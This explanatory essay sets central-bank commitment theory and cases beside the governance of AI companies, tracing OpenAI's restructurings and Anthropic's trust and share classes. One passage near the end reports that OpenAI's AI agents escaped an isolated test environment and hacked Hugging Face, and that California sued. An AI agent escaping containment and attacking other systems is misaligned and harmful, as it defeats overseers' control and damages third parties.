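Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government hand control of inflation to someone who dislikes it more than the government does. Suppose it appoints a central banker who gives output a quarter of the weight the government does, so her loss is π² + ¼(y − 4)². People now expect 1 percent inflation, because at that rate she has no reason to raise it further. The government's own loss falls from 32 to 17.

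The drawback appears in a crisis. Suppose a shock cuts output by 10 percent, and that such shocks are so rare that people still expect 1 percent inflation. The banker lets inflation rise to 3 percent, and output falls 8 percent below normal. The government would have let inflation rise to 7.5 percent, and output would have fallen only 3.5 percent. By the government's own measure, its loss is 153 under the banker and would be 112.5 if it took over.

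In a 1992 article in the *American Economic Review*, Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty fixed beforehand. In this example, overruling her would gain the government 4.5 in an ordinary year and 40.5 in the crisis. Any penalty between the two keeps it from interfering in ordinary years and still lets it act in a crisis. The logic is much like that of the trade escape clauses, except that here the rule-maker overrules an agent it appointed.

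Lohmann found that the government never has to use its power to overrule the central banker. The banker knows how much the government would lose by overruling her, and she gives way just enough to make it not worthwhile. If that loss is 20, she raises inflation in the crisis from 3 percent to about 4.3 percent, and the government does not intervene. A banker who has never been overruled may therefore have given way a good deal, and outsiders cannot tell whether she did or whether nobody wanted to overrule her. The same doubt applies to any corporate trustee with a veto that owners could remove.

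In 1995 the American economist Bennett McCallum objected to a related proposal, that governments should write contracts penalising central bankers for inflation. He argued that this only relocates the problem, because the government has to enforce the contract, and a government tempted to cause inflation will be tempted not to enforce it. The same objection applies to Lohmann's penalty for overriding the central bank if the government can waive it, as Hobbes would have expected a sovereign to be able to do. McCallum also thought that a central bank might not need any such device, because its officials can see that surprise inflation gains them nothing over time and can decline to try it.

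### What the inflation record shows

In a 1993 article, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence by its legal and institutional arrangements, such as who appointed its officials and whether it had to finance the government. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had average inflation of about 3 percent. In Spain, Italy and New Zealand, whose banks were among the least independent, it was about 7 to 8.5 percent. Central bank independence didn't seem to slow growth or raise unemployment.

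With 16 countries, the comparison can't show that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the early 1990s that both came from politics. In some countries, banks and other lenders, who lose when inflation reduces the value of what they are owed, were powerful enough to insist on stable prices. Those countries also tended to make their central banks independent. Once Posen accounted for the financial sector's opposition to inflation, a central bank's legal independence explained little.

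Other work suggests that a statute's wording can be a poor guide to practice. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that the legal independence of central banks was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governments replaced the central bank's governor was a better predictor of inflation.

If Posen is right, a statute may do little by itself, and copying Germany's law would not have given another country Germany's low inflation. The statute can still help, because a lobby for stable prices can defend a published rule more easily than a general preference.

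### The Bank of England and Turkey's central bank

Britain is a better test of timing. On 6 May 1997, days after the Labour Party won a general election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. He had not promised this in the campaign, and investors were surprised. Economists estimate expected inflation from the gap in yield between ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. That gap narrowed at once and kept narrowing for the next two years. Inflation was falling in many countries at the time, which may explain part of the later narrowing but not the immediate reaction.

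Investors reacted this way to a promise that Parliament could repeal at any time. Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 also lets the Treasury, by order, give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must first consult the governor and then put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 sitting days unless both houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power, not even when inflation passed 11 percent in October 2022.

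The Act also leaves the target to the government, which has to publish it, so ministers can change it only in public. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why.

Turkey also gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, after a financial crisis. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, a decree gave the president control over the governor's appointment. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed one governor in July 2019 and another in November 2020. He dismissed a third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its main rate to 19 percent. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened.

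The next governor cut the interest rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021, and the lira lost about 44 percent of its value against the dollar that year. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. Erdoğan appointed officials who raised rates, eventually to 50 percent, only after he won re-election in May 2023.

Erdoğan, Turkey's president, broke the rule publicly and the penalty came within hours, yet he carried on for two years. A penalty restrains someone only if he would rather keep the rule than suffer the penalty. The lira's fall hurt Turkish households first, and Erdoğan still won the election. In Barro and Gordon's terms, he may also have valued the present too highly for the loss of trust to matter. Or he may have believed his own theory of interest rates and so seen no loss in breaking the rule.

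### The Federal Reserve in court

Recent events in the United States have tested how firmly a statute protects the officials who set interest rates. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 lets a president remove members of the central bank's board only "for cause". President Donald Trump repeatedly attacked the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, for not cutting rates. The possibility that he would dismiss Powell unsettled financial markets, according to Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique* (May 2025). A Supreme Court order then eased those worries. It let Trump keep two labour officials out of their jobs, but it called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", so the court's reasoning need not extend to the bank.

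In August 2025, Trump dismissed Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Scripps News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump’s removal of Fed Gov. Lisa Cook* reports that no president had fired a sitting governor before, and that nobody has charged Cook with a crime. She sued, calling the allegations a pretext for removing her over interest rates, and a judge let her stay in office during the case.

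On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four against lifting the judge's order. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts rested the decision on procedure, because Trump had not given Cook the chance, required by statute, to dispute the charges. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissing her, and it left the facts to the lower courts. Trump promised "appropriate action". Powell had stayed on as a governor after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, as AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports.

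On the same day, the court's six conservative justices upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although federal law required a reason for that too. They overturned a 91-year-old precedent. According to AP, the reasoning extends to other agencies, including those that oversee labour relations and consumer products.

Congress had promised both women much the same protection, but only Cook's survived, by a single vote. Roberts's reasons were historical and procedural, including that the Federal Reserve and the national banks before it had always been independent of the president. The justices surely also knew that investors would have reacted badly to a different result, though Roberts did not give this as a reason. Nobody could have learned from the statutes that commitments with almost the same wording would differ so much in strength. A court can also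 undo a legislature's commitment without the legislature changing its mind. In the same way, judges who read a company's charter differently from its founders may one day release the company from its mission.

### What an AI company's mission has in common with low inflation

Britain's promise to leave interest rates to the Bank of England gained credibility even though Parliament could repeal it, and four features seem to explain why. Everyone can see a breach, because the Treasury has to publish its target and any directions it gives the Bank. Investors react within minutes, so a government that loosens policy soon pays more to borrow. Statisticians outside the Bank publish a monthly inflation figure that people can compare with the target. Lenders, savers and pensioners lose money when prices rise, so they have reason to defend the rule. Turkey had the same features to some degree, but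 they failed because its president was willing to accept the penalty.

Outsiders can detect some breaches of an AI company's commitments. A Delaware company that amends its charter has to file the amendment with the state, where anyone can obtain it. If a company edits a safety policy on its website, readers who kept the old version can catch the change. Other breaches are much harder to spot, such as cutting the time testers get or classifying a new system as an update. xAI's loss of its benefit corporation status went unreported for more than a year.

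No monthly figure shows whether a company is benefiting humanity. Narrower pledges, such as Alder and Birch's 90-day rule, are closer to an inflation target, but the company usually decides what counts as a new system and often reports its own results. By contrast, the public judges the Bank of England by a price index that the Bank does not compile. A pledge may also go years without restraining anything, as Alder's did, whereas a central bank builds its reputation by deciding on interest rates every few weeks.

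The largest difference is who can impose a penalty. Inflation harms people who have lent the government money, and they can charge more for the next loan. The people whom an unsafe AI system might harm have no similar power over the company. Its investors do, but dropping the mission may make their shares more valuable, as repealing the testing rule would have done in the earlier example. Investors would then reward the company for breaking its word. An accident could change that, but only after people had been harmed.

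Some people could punish a broken commitment, as lenders do in monetary policy. Employees who joined for the mission can leave, which may hurt a company more than bad press because companies compete hard for researchers. But many employees also own the company's stock, which makes them investors too. Business customers who depend on a system's safety can switch to a rival that offers something comparable. Legislators can respond to a broken pledge by passing a law, though seldom quickly.

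Founders who want their commitment to hold can give customers more power to enforce it. They could write contracts that let hospitals and banks leave and recover part of their fees if the company releases a system without the promised examination. Those customers would then have a financial reason to watch for a breach and the means to penalise it at once. But they would still be protecting their own interests, and might accept a discount instead if the risk fell mainly on other people.

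## How OpenAI loosened its commitments from 2015 to 2026

For most of OpenAI's history, its own directors judged whether it was keeping to its mission, and the main outsiders who could legally object were the state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Customers have never had contracts that let them enforce the mission. OpenAI changed its structure several times between 2015 and 2025, but the attorneys general publicly intervened only in the last change, which they altered considerably.

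### A charity that promised to be open

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. They wanted it to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its certificate of incorporation, it would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

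A nonprofit like OpenAI has no stockholders who could vote to drop its purpose. Its directors choose their own successors and can rewrite the purpose, but charity law requires them to use its assets for charitable ends, and an attorney general can sue them. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The public therefore had a representative outside the company who could refuse to release it from its mission.

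The promise of openness weakened first, and no attorney general objected. Less than a month after the launch, Sutskever emailed Musk that it would make sense to share less as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI, partly because someone unscrupulous might use the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it. By 2020 it was selling access to its language model GPT-3 while keeping the model itself private. This probably didn't break its certificate, which promised openness only "when applicable". But its founders had agreed on a condition for openness without telling the public.

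### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a page of principles that is not a charter in the legal sense. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

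Few companies have made a promise that could require them to give up their business. But OpenAI could rewrite the page whenever it liked, and it reserved for itself every judgement the promise depends on, including whether a rival is safe enough and how close it is. This is the room for judgement that Schelling warned about.

The promise has outlasted most of OpenAI's other early commitments. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general made its business adopt the Charter's principles. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, welcomed this but pointed out that the promise isn't legally binding on the business because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The campaign also asked OpenAI to explain how it would put the promise into practice. That question is becoming urgent. Christiano's *Personal statement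 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and a rival could be just as close.

### A hundred times the investment

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could share in the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive any profits beyond that. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

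OpenAI said it made the change for financial reasons. It expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and a charity can't offer its staff stock. It later said its donations had totaled only about $130 million. The nonprofit's directors approved the change, and the investors accepted terms advising them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The cap was an unusual promise, but it would probably never cost anyone money, because very few investments return a hundred times the amount invested. It would matter if one company built AGI and became enormously rich, which is the future OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

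In 2019 OpenAI expected to give later investors lower caps. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the company had instead arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in less than four years, and the $1 billion limit on the $10 million investment would reach about $6.2 billion in ten. The investors, who stood to gain, agreed to the increase with the company. The nonprofit stood to lose the difference, and its only say was through the directors who already ran the company. Not For Private Gain complained in late 2025 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its caps.

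### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. The investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had explained their decision badly. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. They were therefore exposed to the same financial temptation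 that the board was supposed to guard against.

It is unclear whether the directors were defending the mission. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Jesse Fried, who studied the Ben & Jerry's case, described the dismissal to Gioino as an attempt to protect safety that backfired. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. On any of these accounts, the nonprofit's control failed without anyone amending a document.

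At least one of OpenAI's later changes strengthened its safety oversight. In May 2024 the board formed a safety and security committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September the board had reorganised the committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee no longer included Altman and could delay a release.

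### The plan to end nonprofit control

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a conventional structure within two years. By agreeing to this, OpenAI attached a penalty to keeping its old commitments, whereas a commitment device normally penalizes breaking them.

OpenAI published its plan in December. The business would become a PBC that ran its own operations, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and pursue charity in "health care, education, and science". OpenAI said investors putting in this much money wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. Not For Private Gain cites a report that valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen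 told The Markup (2025) that the premium for giving up control was alone worth at least $30 billion.

The nonprofit's board could adopt this plan, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California was also investigating, because OpenAI holds charitable assets in his state. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to act.

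On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with them. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a takeover. Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets that February, and the *Financial Times* reported then that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile bid. Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI still disputed other claims by its critics, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

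### What the attorneys general required

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and Delaware's are much the same.

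| Condition | What it requires | How OpenAI could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares, Class N | The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares |
| Halting a release | The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The Foundation may change the committee's authority after giving the attorney general advance notice |
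| Separate directors | The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must also stay off it | The attorney general would have to agree |
| Mission | The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | The Foundation may approve a change after 21 days' notice |

The PBC's directors must also ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. This is much stricter than the statute's balancing duty, which still governs their other decisions, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a safety question. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule because it does not clearly cover lobbying, for example.

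The notice periods give the attorney general time to act, but not a veto. If the Foundation proposed to weaken the mission, Bonta's office would have three weeks to study the plan, at the Foundation's expense, and could then go to court. Ending the agreement requires written consent from both parties, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it without consulting anyone else.

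According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine tenths of the other shares would have to support it. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* puts Microsoft's stake just after the restructuring at roughly 27 percent, so Microsoft could prevent such a removal by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation's ability to block a removal weakens as the company issues new shares. If its stake fell to 15 percent, 78 percent of the other shares would be enough to remove a director, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

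A more immediate weakness is that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's. These directors supervise themselves, as Hobbes's sovereign does, and the annual training on their separate duties that the memorandum requires seems a weak remedy. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the directors and that they are hardly more constrained now than in 2023, though he doubted that they would do "anything crazy" soon.

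Kolter's committee is the strongest safeguard on paper, but outsiders can't easily tell how it behaves. The September 2024 board resolution that defines its powers is not public, and the memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions. If it never halts a release, outsiders will be unsure what that means, just as they are when Lohmann's central banker is never overruled.

### What the nonprofit received for the cap

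The restructuring abolished the profit cap. In return, the Foundation received its 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Reports from 2023 had put its earlier stake at about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps.

Whether this exchange was fair depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that, under the caps, the first $1 trillion would have gone to investors and employees and everything after that to the nonprofit. The $1 trillion is hypothetical, because OpenAI has not published the real figure, and the example leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.

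| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The new terms leave the Foundation much better off if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but worse off if OpenAI makes profits on the scale the cap was designed for. Someone who thinks such profits from AGI are unlikely could reasonably prefer the new terms, but OpenAI's leaders have never claimed to think that.

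The warrant also gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth, since a tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this might influence the safety committee's decisions about whether to hold back a product.

Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have built AGI and declined to sell it. Those rights no longer exclude AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025).

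### A missing word and a late lawsuit

OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. In earlier tax returns, it described building AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need for a financial return. In its 2024 return, filed in late 2025, it wrote only of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Commentators noticed the missing "safely". Fried told Gioino that he did not think the word mattered much, since the attorneys general had required the Foundation to concentrate on safety anyway. The legal purpose is in the certificate, not the tax return, and the Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including safe development. Removing the phrase about financial return may matter more, though the phrase was no longer true by then.

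Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million and later founded a rival company, sued it and accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit's work into a source of profit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The jurors decided that he had known about the conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

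The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI kept faith with its donors, so the verdict does not show that it did. *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Musk made the same point when he announced that he would appeal. The verdict also does not show that Musk had released the company from its commitments, because a time limit protects a defendant from old claims whether or not anyone has forgiven them. In practice, though, a donor who watches a commitment loosen in public and waits more than three years to sue may be unable to enforce it, which comes close to Madison's idea that people who don't object have tacitly agreed.

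### A new director, a postponed listing and a state lawsuit

The attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 and later worked for the US government's AI standards centre. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. This appears to satisfy the Delaware condition. The California condition refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could equally mean someone already on the board in 2025 or someone serving at the deadline.

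Christiano is an independent-minded choice. In his statement he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is close to the view that credit depends on later conduct.

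OpenAI also moved towards selling shares to the public, then stepped back. On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a listing "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI filed confidential papers with the US securities regulator in June 2026 without deciding on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment work (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month, he said that going public then could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*). He also thought that waiting too long would be bad for the world.

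Delaying its listing is a sacrifice if OpenAI needs the money, but it also benefits the company. Xataka's *OpenAI ya había presentado los papeles para salir a bolsa* (2026) points out that a private company does not have to publish its losses every quarter, and that Altman was already saying in 2023 that superintelligence might require decisions the stock market would find strange. While he delayed the listing, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though for now it keeps new public stockholders from pressing for looser terms.

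On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI. That July, its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. He alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance and that its safety promises deceived people. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company surrender profits from the practices he objects to. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that Bonta was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its new safeguards and published reports.

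The claims in these reports rest on laws that apply to any business, not on the 2025 memorandum. But the deception claim shows how a published promise can constrain a company, since one that never promised safety would be harder to accuse of deceiving people about it. OpenAI could reduce its risk of future deception claims by promising less, which the law on deception would not prevent.

### Release or adaptation

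Critics argue that the people the commitments were meant to restrain repeatedly released themselves from them. The nonprofit's directors approved the capped-profit company, investors and the company raised the cap, and a board whose members nearly all sat on both sides of the deal then agreed to abolish the cap. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. If the critics are right, the nonprofit, like Ann, was free to release itself from its commitments.

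OpenAI's defenders can answer that nobody in 2015 knew what advanced AI would cost. Reported forecasts of the cash OpenAI will burn by 2030 range from about $280 billion (SmartAsset) to $665 billion (Xataka). A charity living on donations could not have stayed near the front of the field, and a laboratory that falls far behind has little influence over how AGI turns out. OpenAI had said in the 2018 Charter that it expected to need substantial resources, and it announced the main changes publicly. It has kept the aim of benefiting all of humanity, and the nonprofit still appoints the directors and now owns far more than before. Fried partly agrees. He told Gioino that after OpenAI first chose to be a nonprofit, it never really chose its structure, because each version was the best it could manage under its existing constraints.

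OpenAI's need for capital explains some of these changes much better than others. It explains the for-profit subsidiary, since donations had fallen far short. It may explain the end of the cap, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion while the cap was in force. It does not explain the December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI kept a weaker form of that control and still raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, so its investors evidently did not need the change. However, the cap was gone by then, and investors may have cared more about that.

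The sequence also does poorly on Holton's test for resolutions. A company that writes a mission for the age of AGI should expect investors to ask for better terms. The amount of money OpenAI needed was a surprise, and a good reason to reconsider how to raise it. But that gave OpenAI no obvious reason to raise the cap without telling the public, or to make investors' money refundable if the company kept its structure.

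The attorneys general preserved only part of the original nonprofit structure, but much more than the December 2024 plan would have. They restored the nonprofit's power to appoint the directors, kept the safety committee outside the business, and required safety decisions to ignore profit. The restructuring they oversaw removed the cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Delaware's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the terms, but the public cannot do the same without knowing the old caps and the size of the warrant. OpenAI deserves some credit for accepting the conditions instead of fighting them in court. But since it had proposed to end the nonprofit's control, the surviving safeguards are better evidence of the regulators' commitment than of its own.

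As far as is publicly known, neither attorney general has since agreed to loosen the conditions. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask them to if the structure makes it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price. Bonta is unlikely to agree while he is suing the company. But both attorneys general are elected, and their successors will also have the power to loosen the conditions.

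## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can override it

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general represents the public when it changes its structure, as two did when OpenAI changed its own. Anthropic's seven founders, all former OpenAI employees, instead created an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees own no stock in Anthropic. But the trust's designers included a way to change it without the trustees' agreement. According to early accounts, the stockholders, who were mostly investors, held that power. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave the founders a majority of the stockholders' votes, and at least one close reader of the filings thinks the founders now also hold the power to override the trustees.

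### Trustees without shares

Anthropic was already a PBC when it set up the trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to weigh profit against the public interest in decisions that might affect people far beyond the company. The PBC form provides little of either, because stockholders elect the directors and only stockholders can sue them.

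The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the number of directors they could elect was to grow over time. In December 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust elected one of five directors. It was due to gain the right to elect a second in July 2024 and a third, which would make a majority, that November.

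The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They have no authority over the company's staff. The spokesperson said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 filing either. But a company's board can dismiss its chief executive, so directors the trustees elected could do so if they agreed.

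When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers worried that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them that it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Israel had a point, because Anthropic's directors must at least weigh stockholders' interests, while OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for stockholders. That makes a sudden dismissal less likely at Anthropic, but nothing in the design rules it out.

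### The failsafe clause

The trust agreement, which governs the trustees, allowed three ways of amending the trust. One let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The designers called this clause "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees", because the arrangement was new and the trustees might have made serious mistakes that nobody could overrule. The required supermajority was to rise over time, so the trust would be easiest to change while it had the least power.

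As the designers described the clause, stockholders needed only enough votes to use it. Unlike the escape clauses in trade agreements, it didn't require them to show an emergency, give reasons or pay a penalty.

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the trust's designers had said how many stockholder votes it took to overrule the trustees. If stockholders could do so whenever they disliked a decision, the trust would have no independent power, and Anthropic had published nothing to show that they couldn't. He was also puzzled that the company and certain long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust. A trust set up to serve a purpose has no beneficiaries who can sue, so its founding document has to name someone else to enforce it. Even so, this trust could be enforced by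 the people it was meant to restrain.

Stein-Perlman later examined Anthropic's charter and was more reassured. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that changing the articles that protect the trust required both a level of support that the charter called the Transfer Approval Threshold and the agreement of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, the other two would have needed the votes of at least two of the trust's directors. He thought the protections looked consistent with a real attempt to make the trust independent.

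In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) examined a newer version of the charter in October, shortly before the listing, and found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. One clause allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

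Delaware law suggests why stockholders would have a power to change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust could block a charter amendment in two ways, through the directors it elects and through the separate vote that Class T stock gets on changes that harm its powers. Acting on the trust itself would therefore be an easier way to overrule unwilling trustees.

Loops also noticed references to a voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. It wasn't public either, and it might have limited the trustees' choice of directors. The charter entitled the trust to advance notice of some decisions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a stronger power, to stop company decisions, but on loops's reading the trust could do that only through the directors it had elected.

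For more than three years, people praised or doubted Anthropic's trust without knowing how many votes it would take to end it. The secrecy is weak evidence that the threshold was not very high, since a company with a very high one would gain by publishing it. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 documents attached to the company's application to sell shares to the public. Anthropic deserves only a little credit for disclosing it then, because companies that go public have to file their important agreements.

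### Five classes of stock

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock on its cover pages.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
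|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

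The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so selling new shares can't dilute its vote. New shares can dilute a foundation's stake or weaken a two-thirds clause, as in the earlier example of Cedar.

The change also took a board seat from investors. Under the charter that loops examined, holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, elected one of the seven directors. Holders of common stock elected two, and the trust elected four. Using the final prospectus that Anthropic gave to buyers of its shares, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote now elects all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves. Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of the outstanding stock but can't vote on any of those three directors.

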